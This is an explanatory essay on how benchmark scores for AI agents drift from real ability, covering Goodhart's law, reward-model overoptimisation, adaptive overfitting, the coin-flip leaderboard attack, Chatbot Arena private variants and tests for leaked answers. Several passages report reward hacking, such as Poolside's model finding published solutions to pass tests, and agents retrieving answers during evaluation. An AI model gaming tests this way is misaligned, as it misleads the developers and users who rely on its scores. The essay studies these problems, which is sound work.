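Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, instruments may under-report wind speed once the wind exceeds what they were built for. On SWE-bench Verified, agents had to get better at finding bugs to make the early gains, but the last points depended partly on quirks of the tests. Ten more points meant a noticeably better programmer among early agents, but a buyer would be wrong to expect the same near the top of the scale.

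Causal Goodhart can occur when a measure and a goal are correlated because they share a cause. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on one test will probably predict scores on the other less well than before. With agents, a high SWE-bench score may at first have reflected broad programming ability, which also helps on other code. Training on thousands of exercises in the benchmark's format can raise the score without improving that ability to the same degree. The agent need not get worse at anything for its score to become less useful for predicting how well it does other work.

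Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with different aims and is the form closest to Campbell's law. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story they treat as doubtful. British authorities in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Similarly, Poolside rewarded its model for passing tests, and the model found published solutions.

Whether a case is causal or adversarial depends on whose goal is at stake. Manheim and Garrabrant treat a teacher changing grades as a causal case if the teacher relies on the grades, and as an adversarial case if someone else does. Likewise, a developer that narrows its training because it misunderstands its own benchmark is making a causal mistake. If it knowingly narrows its training to impress customers who buy by leaderboard position, the problem is adversarial for those customers.

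### Effort moves to what the score rewards

Economists have studied a related problem in pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication because the tests didn't measure them.

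In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's models, a homeowner hires a contractor who can put effort into finishing on time, which can be measured, or into care and helpful advice, which can't. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain amount and will divide that effort as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, each hour moved from care to speed earns the contractor more and takes no extra effort, so all the effort goes into speed. If a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner pays for more work and gets nothing of value. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in that case the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

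The result depends on the two kinds of effort competing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for cases where they compete only partly or help each other, and it can support weaker or stronger incentives. If the measurement is exact and the worker would put some effort into both tasks, the best reward for the measured task is B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder further work on the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of the measured one, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as the worker does more of the unmeasured task itself. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best reward is 0.5 when C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 when the ratio is −0.5 because practice at one task makes the other easier.

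Benchmark-like tasks compete with work that no popular benchmark covers for a developer's researchers, computing and budget for training environments. Time spent on bug-fixing exercises, for example, can't be spent on ambiguous requests. But an agent has to find its way around unfamiliar code in both kinds of work, so training for one may help with the other. Developers can also lose revenue if a product disappoints customers and they leave. Barber and Denain found that developers were already buying office tasks that coding benchmarks don't reward.

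Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the theory directly to benchmarks. In their model, a benchmark's designer decides how much each item counts towards the total score, and an AI developer then chooses how much to spend on each way of improving its model. The developer's best choice depends on those weights, how much each activity raises each item's score, and what the activity costs. The items' social value affects that choice only if the designer builds it into the weights. For a single item with social value w, the best weight is w × x/(x + rs), where x is how readily effort improves the item, s is the noise in its score, and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. If x and rs are equal, the item should count for half its social value.

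Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, was the most efficient way to improve about half of the items in a standard set of question-answering benchmarks. Reinforcement learning was most efficient for a third, and more pretraining for only 14%. Developers trying to raise a plain average score would therefore favour whatever fine-tuning can improve. The estimates come from small models that answer in a single token (a word or piece of a word), so they may not hold for agents. The measure of social value is also narrow, since it is based only on which tasks workers want AI to automate or help with.

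Contestants in machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle seem to respond in the same way. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) uses contestants' code to estimate where their effort went, and describes them putting too much into mechanical work that raises the measured result and too little into the creative work the organisers want. AI has made the mechanical work easy, which increases the temptation to favour it.

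### A two-skill example

Real work often requires more of an agent than a benchmark tests. Let a be the probability that the agent can solve a fully specified task, which is all the benchmark measures, and b the probability that it handles whatever the specification leaves out, such as an ambiguous request or an unwritten project rule. If a real task needs both and the two are independent, the probability that the agent succeeds is a × b.

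| | a | b | Benchmark score | Field success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60% | 30% |
| New agent, b improves slightly | 0.9 | 0.55 | 90% | 49.5% |
| New agent, b stays the same | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90% | 45% |
| New agent, b falls | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% | 27% |

When b improves slightly, the score gains 30 points and field success gains 19.5. The gap between them widens from 30 points to 40.5, but users have a much better agent. Field success also grows proportionally faster than the score, reaching 1.65 times its old level while the score reaches 1.5 times. It therefore helps to check whether a comparison uses points or ratios before calling progress in the field slow.

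When b stays at 0.5, field success gains 15 points, half the increase in the score. The agent has not become worse at anything, and the developer may not have tuned it to the benchmark. If a job requires two skills and the score measures only one, the score will rise by more points than success at the whole job whenever the other skill stays the same and is less than perfect.

Field success declines only in the last row. With a at 0.9, it falls below its old level only if b drops below one third. That requires training to damage the untested skill, not merely neglect it. This could happen with a benchmark like SWE-bench, which has no user to answer questions, if automatic graders reward an agent for guessing when it should ask.

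In practice the two skills are probably not independent. If tasks that are hard for one skill tend to be hard for the other, an agent will complete more than a × b of all tasks, so the exact figures would change.

### Where more optimisation makes things worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) of OpenAI measured how far an imperfect score can be optimised before real quality declines. They studied reward models, which are language models that learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers use them to train chatbots. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the team used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth.

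The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The team used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of the results. They then optimised a chatbot's answers for the proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward that changes the chatbot itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from the original chatbot's, they used d, the square root of a standard statistical distance called KL divergence. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so n has to grow very quickly for d to grow at all. The gold scores, R, fitted these curves:

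- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly it fades. The gold score peaks where the curve's slope is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n curve. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. By 60,000 answers it has fallen to about 1.16. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who saw only that score would not notice the decline.

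Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the chatbot from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely moved the turning point.

Regressional Goodhart with normal errors would slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it, so something else must explain why the score fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may always be better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

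Later researchers have found similar curves under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines newer methods that train a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula still fitted when GPT-4's judgments replaced the gold score, so removing the proxy did not remove the problem. Correcting for answer length did not remove it either, and might have made it worse. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a new law that accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, it explained 97 to 99% of the variation. They also note that real performance may level off instead of falling.

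These coefficients don't carry over to SWE-bench, which doesn't use a learned proxy. Gao and colleagues also warned that their trends might not hold once models could actively manipulate the proxy, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. Poolside's experience suggests that the warning now applies.

### What the law can't settle

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation covers fewer aspects of quality than people care about. Any benchmark fits that description. The paper also proposes an index to predict, before release, which aspects will suffer and how badly relative to one another. Even if the argument is correct, the distortion could be too small for a user to notice.

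None of these models can predict the size of the gap without measurements. The regressional formula requires the variance of the error, including errors that repeat every time. In the multitask model, the sign of one term determines whether work on the benchmark helps or harms everything else. Gao and colleagues could locate a turning point only because they had a gold score to compare with, and benchmarks have no such score for real work.

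Goodhart's law is therefore a reason to look for a gap, but not evidence that one exists. If an agent's score rises from 60% to 90%, the law is compatible with both the 19.5-point gain and the 3-point loss in the two-skill example. It is also compatible with METR's inconclusive comparison of slopes. Telling these cases apart requires measuring b, or field success itself, without using the benchmark.

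## How much repeated use of the same test inflates a score

Suppose a developer rewords an agent's instructions in a way that makes no real difference, but the agent happens to solve eight more of a benchmark's 500 tasks. The developer keeps the new wording and builds the next version on it. After another useless change, the agent solves five fewer tasks, so the developer drops that change. Adaptive overfitting builds up as the developer repeats this process. After a hundred rounds, the agent has accumulated changes that coincided with good scores, some only by luck.

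Luck can inflate a score in two ways. An agent may have a good run, in which case its score will probably fall when the developer runs it again. Or a change to the agent may suit these 500 tasks better than others of the same kind. Rerunning the test doesn't remove that advantage, which disappears only on new tasks. Most of the theory concerns the second, because statisticians developed it for programs that give the same answers every time.

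### A guarantee for systems fixed in advance

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result about a developer who chooses all the systems before seeing any scores. Let a benchmark have n tasks, drawn independently from some larger supply. For a single system, the probability that its score differs from its true success rate by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). With k systems, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large. Setting this probability equal to a small number d and solving for ε gives:

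ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

With 500 tasks and d = 0.05, the limit is 6.1 percentage points for one system, 10.3 for 1,000 systems and 13.2 for a million systems. It grows slowly with the number of systems because only the logarithm of that number enters the formula. Typical errors are much smaller than the limit.

The formula no longer applies when the developer uses earlier scores to choose each system. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that requires no skill. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits 500 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. About half will score above 50% by luck. The attacker discards the others, then answers each question by majority vote among the remaining sheets. Each of these sheets matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their advantages. The final sheet should score about 71% on this test,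 but only 50% on any other questions.

The best of the 500 original sheets would have scored only about 57%, and the formula gives a limit of 10 points for 500 systems fixed in advance. The final sheet's score exceeds that limit because the sheet depends on all the earlier scores. The guarantee would hold again only if the formula counted every system the developer might have submitted after every possible sequence of scores. Even if the developer learned only "better" or "worse" each time, k rounds would allow 2^k sequences. The logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, so the possible error grows with √(k/n) instead of √((ln k)/n).

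### Scoring that gives less away

The attack depends on the information in each score, so a test's operators can weaken it by revealing less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) designed a "reusable holdout" on this principle in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. A holdout is data that an analyst keeps back from training to check the result.

A simulation shows how an ordinary holdout fails. It used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, then built a model from the 500 that correlated most strongly in training. The model scored over 63% on the holdout because checking each attribute against the holdout, which looks like good practice, had fitted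 the model to chance correlations in that set.

The Thresholdout algorithm keeps the analyst from accessing the holdout directly. It compares a model's results on the training data and the holdout. If they are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the holdout result with random noise added. This reveals little about the holdout as long as the analyst's models mostly don't overfit, so the holdout can be used for an enormous number of queries before it stops being reliable.

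Blum and Hardt's Ladder does something similar for a public leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if the submission beats the same team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A team's score can rise by that margin only a limited number of times between 0% and 100%, so far fewer sequences of scores are possible. The worst-case error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. A version without a preset margin requires an improvement of about one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best.

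The Ladder held up well against the coin-flip attack, while an ordinary leaderboard's error grew rapidly. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition. The Ladder's rankings hardly differed from the originals, because the contestants had overfitted very little.

Neither method can protect a benchmark whose tasks and tests are public. A developer can run SWE-bench Verified on its own machines as often as it likes, and no operator controls what the developer sees.

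### New images for old tests

By the late 2010s, researchers had competed for almost ten years on the same two image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many expected a good part of the progress to be adaptive overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets and running old and new models on them.

The researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the same larger collection, and two of them did the labelling that students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 images uploaded to the photo site Flickr in a similar period to the originals, and paid online workers to pick out those that matched each category, using instructions based on the original ones.

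Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, where the loss amounted to about five years of progress. A first study of CIFAR-10, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had found similar drops. But the ranking barely changed, and the better models lost less:

| Test and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
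|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Later models led earlier ones by more on new images than on the original tests. Each point gained on the original test came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If the lead had come from overfitting, it would have shrunk on the new images.

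Recht and colleagues attribute the fall to some combination of chance in drawing the new images, overfitting to the old test, and differences in how hard the two sets of images are. Chance could explain only about a point on ImageNet, and they think differences in difficulty explain most of the fall. To test this, they made three ImageNet sets from the same pool of Flickr photos. In the set closest to the original, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image as a match for its category, and accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. Accuracy was 3.2 points below the original in a set where the average was 85%, and 2.1 points above it in a set of the most frequently picked images, where the average was 93%. All the images were correctly labelled, so a detail of how they were selected changed accuracy by about 14 points.

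A harder test can lower every score without changing the ranking. In a simplified version of the paper's model, a classifier's accuracy is Φ(s − μ), where s is its skill, μ is the difficulty of the images and Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve. When μ is 0, a classifier with a skill of 1 scores 84.1% and one with a skill of 2 scores 97.7%. When μ is 0.5, they score 69.1% and 93.3%. The weaker classifier loses 15 points and the stronger one 4.4, so the gap widens from 13.6 points to 24.2, much as it did on CIFAR-10.

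This explanation has two weaknesses. Workers matched images to their labels slightly more often in the closest new ImageNet set than in the original, where the average was 71%. The new images were therefore slightly easier by that measure, so something else must have made them harder for the models. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers all models' scores on new images by about the same amount. Ruling it out would require old and new test items that differ only by chance.

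### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle shuffles each competition's test data and divides it into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but their scores on the private part decide the winner at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their private scores would be lower than their public ones.

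The competitions showed little sign that repeated use of the same test inflated scores. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, private scores rose almost exactly in step with public ones. The other competition had not split its test data at random. Inflation was more likely among the leading submissions, because their makers had probably adapted them most, but even there it was usually below 1 percentage point. In an insurance competition with 24,532 submissions, the top tenth had public scores about 1 percentage point higher than their private scores, at accuracies around 55%.

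Some overfitting probably occurred. In the largest competitions, many gaps were bigger than a random split of the data would produce, and the top tenth of submissions deviated most from what chance predicts. But with nearly 200,000 test items, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant.

The competitions with large gaps are a warning for anyone who uses a small benchmark. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of these gaps to data that the hosts had not split randomly or to tiny test sets. One competition had 400 public and 100 private items, and another had 209 of each. A third had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people.

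Automated searches seem to overfit more often than these contestants did. As a rough guide, *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of programs that search for a model's best settings, found no such overfitting in about 60% of searches and some in the other 40%.

### Why the damage was so small

Unlike the coin-flip attacker, researchers usually build on a result only when it clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that this is in effect running the Ladder. Recht and colleagues add that image researchers chose from a narrow range of models, since they used standard methods on a fixed set of training images and kept only models that learned those images well. Among these, there may have been few that did well on the test but badly elsewhere.

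The models also resembled one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that a test can be reused more times before its scores become inflated if the models tried on it make mostly the same mistakes. If two models agree on 95% of the images, only the other 5% can separate their scores, which limits how much luck can favour one over the other. Progress is still possible, because two models that agree on 85% of images can differ by as much as 15 points in accuracy.

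*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work by Feldman and colleagues (2019), who found that reusing a test does less harm when each question has many possible answers. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so someone trying to inflate a score by guessing learns little from each ImageNet guess.

### The best of 20 versions

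Some of this protection depends on large tests. If an agent with a true success rate of 80% is tested on 500 independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, which is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. The top-scoring version therefore looks about 3.3 points better than it is. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and adds the limit from the earlier formula.

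| Number of tasks | Standard error at 80% | Lucky lead of the best of 20 | Limit for 1,000 systems fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the new ImageNet set) | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.8 points | 3.3 points | 10.3 points |
| 89 (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 4.2 points | 7.9 points | 24.4 points |

The 3.3-point figure applies only if each version's successes are independent of the others'. In practice, versions of one agent mostly solve and fail the same tasks. If the whole test happens to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't increase the highest scorer's lead. Independent versions with an 80% success rate would disagree on 32% of the tasks. If any two disagreed on only 8%, the winner's lead from luck would be halved, to about 1.7 points.

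Devstral-2's scores varied between runs by about 1 point, so the best of 20 runs of the unchanged agent would score about 1.9 points above its average. A developer can easily remove this kind of luck by running the top-scoring version again and reporting only the new result. The developer needs different tasks to find out whether that version merely suits the benchmark's tasks.

Related tasks can make the problem worse. Because SWE-bench Verified draws heavily on Django, a change that happens to suit Django's code can affect many tasks at once. The effective number of tasks is therefore lower than 500, just as 4,000 recordings from seven people provide less information than 4,000 independent ones.

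### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about choosing among many versions concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that a few large developers could test many versions there privately and withhold the results they didn't like. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the average score by about two standard errors by chance.

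Private testing also shows developers what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which they could use to improve later versions of their models.

The site's operators rejected much of this. They said their policy prevents developers from simply reporting their highest private test score, because the site publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. They also argued that trying several versions and releasing the one people prefer is a legitimate way to improve a product, and that this isn't unfair to developers that submit fewer versions.

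The reply is partly convincing. If the variants really differ, picking the best gives users a better chatbot by the voters' standard, and votes cast after release will gradually correct a lucky score. But the reply doesn't address the complaint that some developers had many more chances than others to learn from the voters.

In April 2025 Meta advertised a score that put its Llama 4 Maverick second on the leaderboard. The problem there was simpler than luck, because the score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version Meta had released to the public later ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they intended it, and they revised their rules.

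### What changes with agents

The image and Kaggle studies make it unlikely that an agent's score comes mostly from reusing a test. The crude attack would also fail, since a random change to a program's code almost never passes its tests. But several conditions that protected image researchers are weaker for agent developers.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks than ImageNet, and developers can learn more from each run. A total score on 500 tasks takes one of 501 values, which is about 9 bits of information. A list of which tasks the agent passed can hold up to 500 bits. The full record of each attempt also shows where the agent went wrong, so a developer can add an instruction that fixes that specific failure. ImageNet researchers could also look at individual mistakes, but their usual workflow did not let them give the model instructions for each image.

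Agent developers also choose their training data, whereas Recht and colleagues' argument about a narrow choice of models relied on a fixed training set. When an agent fails at a certain kind of task, its developer can train the model on similar exercises. If the skill doesn't carry over to other work, the developer has adapted the model itself to the test.

No study has repeated the ImageNet experiment with agents developed over a decade. When an agent does worse on new tasks, repeated use of the same test could be the reason, but so could leaked answers or benchmark-specific tuning. Experiments with automatic optimisers avoid some of this uncertainty because the researchers know which tasks the optimiser saw.

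### Three optimisers on Terminal-Bench 2.0

An agent optimiser is a program that carries out the developer's loop automatically. It runs an agent on a set of tasks, has a language model study the results and propose changes to the scaffold, and keeps changes that raise the score. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested three of them on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same agent and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

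- GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions.
- Meta Harness used a coding agent to edit the scaffold's code.
- RELAI-VCL could change instructions, tools or code, but rejected any change that made the agent fail at something it could already do.

Each optimiser had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 tasks. The researchers then tested the resulting agent on those tasks and on 10 new ones, running each task twice. Finally, each optimiser had another 200 attempts on all 22 tasks. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of successful runs.

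| Agent | 12 practised tasks (24 runs) | 10 new tasks (20 runs) | All 22 after the second round (44 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not optimised | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

GEPA's version of the agent improved on the tasks used to optimise it but did worse than the original agent on new ones. Overfitting might explain this, since its instructions grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and to 195 in the second, and the added text consisted of lessons named after individual tasks. Meta Harness made general repairs, such as better detection of when a command has finished. These added only one successful run on the tasks used for optimisation, but four on the new ones.

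The scores alone are very weak evidence of overfitting. GEPA and the original agent differ by three runs on the new tasks, which could easily be chance. Across all 22 tasks, the difference after the first round was one run, 24 successes against 25. Meta Harness's drop from 30 successes to 26 in the second round could also be chance. GEPA's task-by-task instructions are better evidence than its score.

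Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, the company behind RELAI-VCL, and they conclude that gains accumulated only when the optimiser rejected changes that broke earlier successes. RELAI-VCL had the best total at each stage, but Meta Harness, which lacks that rule, did slightly better on the new tasks. The rule could still plausibly help, because it accepts fewer changes, as the Ladder does, and a change that fixes one task without harming any other is less likely to work only on that task. A proper test would need many more tasks and would preferably be run by researchers with no commercial interest in the optimisers.

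### Agents that write their own tests

An agent that builds software can also write the test it optimises for. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AppSci-Bench*, using seven business jobs such as checking suppliers' invoices or rebooking airline passengers. In each job, a language model had to question a simulated customer, build an agent for the work and submit it for testing on unseen data. In one setting, the researchers also told the model to write its own benchmark and keep improving its agent until the score stopped rising or the budget ran out.

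The agents' scores on the builders' own benchmarks soon had little room to rise. In 86 of 132 builds, the agent reached a nearly perfect score, on average by the second or third round of testing. In 26 builds, it did so on the first try, before any optimisation. These benchmarks were small, with a median of 7.5 examples.

Srivastava and colleagues followed 13 builds by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that still had room for improvement. The score on the builder's own tests rose by 16.9 points on average, but the score on the hidden test rose by only 3.2. On the airline job the rises were 37.4 and 6.0 points, and in one build for the invoice job they were 54.9 and zero. The builder's tests were usually right about the direction of change, as the two scores moved the same way on 10 of the 11 steps where both changed. On another six steps, however, the builder accepted a version as better although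 its hidden score hadn't changed.

Adaptive overfitting is only part of the reason. A builder can't test for requirements it doesn't know about, and Claude Opus 4.8 drew out only 59% of what the simulated customer knew, compared with 83% for human participants. Its benchmark would therefore have been too easy even if the model had used it only once. Using the benchmark repeatedly then let the model select changes that suited a handful of examples.

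To find out whether the optimisation helped, the researchers compared 252 builds with and without it, using three models in two scaffolds each. They detected no effect on the hidden test, but their estimates were imprecise. For Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' own scaffold, optimisation appeared to lower the score by 9.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 21.0 to a gain of 2.2.

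## Telling benchmark-specific tuning apart from leaked answers

Three agents can earn the same benchmark score in different ways. One has memorised the answers, another looks them up during the test, and a third has only practised the benchmark's style of task. A tester can tell them apart by changing one condition at a time. Memorised answers don't help on new tasks, and an agent can't look up answers if the tester blocks access to them. Practice at one style of task still helps on new tasks in that style, but less when the style changes.

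### Three comparisons

The tester runs the agent on the original benchmark in the usual way, then makes three comparisons:

1. Rerun the original tasks with published solutions out of reach. A drop points to answer retrieval.
2. Run fresh tasks that someone has made in the same way as the originals. A drop points to contamination or adaptive overfitting.
3. Run tasks that need the same skill in another format. A drop that appears only here points to benchmark-specific tuning.

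It is best to do the rerun first and keep solutions out of reach afterwards. Fresh tasks often have no published solution yet, so an agent that relies on looking answers up will do worse on them, and the tester could mistake those lookups for contamination.

The scores in this table are invented. Only the first column of scores comes from runs in which the agent could reach published solutions.

| Agent | Original tasks, usual setup | Original tasks, solutions out of reach | Fresh tasks, same format | Same skill, another format |
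|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 69% | 68% |
| B | 70% | 55% | 54% | 54% |
| C | 70% | 69% | 58% | 57% |
| D | 70% | 70% | 69% | 55% |
| E | 80% | 72% | 65% | 52% |

Agent A's score holds up in every test. B loses 15 points when it can't reach the solutions and almost nothing after that, so it was retrieving answers. C loses 11 points on fresh tasks, so either its training data included the original tasks or its developer chose versions of the agent that happened to do well on them. D does as well on fresh tasks as on the originals but loses 14 points when the format changes, which suggests benchmark-specific tuning. D may still be a good choice for a customer whose work resembles the benchmark.

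Real agents are more likely to resemble E, which loses 8, 7 and 13 points in turn. This breakdown is rough because the causes overlap. If E can remember a fix that it would otherwise have looked up, it still passes the rerun, and the tester underestimates how often E retrieves answers.

Fresh tasks can't separate contamination from adaptive overfitting. To tell them apart, a tester can look for signs of memorisation, as OpenAI did when it checked whether models could reproduce tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

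Comparing formats requires the most judgment. Suppose a tester replaces SWE-bench's detailed bug reports with vague one-line complaints. If the agent does worse, it may be tuned to the benchmark, or it may be bad at handling vague requests, which is a different skill. Rewriting each report as a chat message with the same details would be a fairer test.

### What else can cause a drop

Fresh tasks may be harder than the original ones. Testers can check this by timing people on both sets, or by running a reference agent that can't have seen either. If the reference agent drops 5 points and the suspect agent drops 12, about 7 points remain unexplained. The subtraction is only approximate, because harder tests lower the scores of weak systems more than those of strong ones, as Recht and colleagues found with image classifiers. A reference agent of similar ability works best, but agents that predate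 a popular benchmark are usually much weaker than current ones.

The run settings also have to stay the same. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official page, gives GPT-5 a public score of 23.1% at launch and 41.8% on the current leaderboard. Most agents on that leaderboard had up to 250 turns and no cost limit, while some had only 50 turns and a cost limit. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on Scale's private tasks at launch. That is 8.2 points below its public score at the time and 26.9 points below its current public score, but most of the larger gap is due to the settings.

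A score can drop by chance when the task sets are small. For two separate sets of n tasks, with pass rates p and q, the standard error of the difference is √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n). If an agent scores 70% on one set and 60% on the other, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6 points with 500 tasks in each set and 13 points with 100. With 100 tasks in each set, the 10-point drop could therefore be due to chance.

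Rerunning the same tasks gives a more precise result than using two separate sets, because the tester can count the tasks whose outcome changed. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, the agent solves 60 only when it can reach solutions and 20 only when it can't. Its score falls by 8 points without access, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. With two separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin would be about 5.9 points.

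### Fresh arithmetic problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared old and fresh tasks for GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The models tested are long out of date, but the study is still a good example of how to match the difficulty of old and fresh tasks.

The team at the data company Scale AI paid people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to produce one that took a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. This check and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. Large numbers are harder for models, so the team then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched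 GSM8K's as closely as possible. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

The team then tested how similar the two sets were:

- People who had to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and over 1,205 attempts a difference that small could be chance.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier.
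- Two old models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. This is a weaker check, since models of that age can solve few such problems.

Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the models that did worse had learned some arithmetic; Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

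Leaked answers probably explain part of this. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's exact text tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the models with the largest drops assigned that text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, hardly dropped at all. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on problems similar to GSM8K's or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

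The GSM1k study shows a drop in scores from GSM8K that a difference in difficulty can't easily explain, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. A model trained on thousands of problems in GSM8K's style should also do well on GSM1k, because the new problems have the same style. The leading models' good results on GSM1k are therefore evidence against heavy contamination, but they don't rule out tuning.

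### Dated coding tasks

The coding benchmarks SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live were designed to keep adding tasks from recent GitHub issues. A tester can then compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. The model can't have memorised fixes written after the cutoff.

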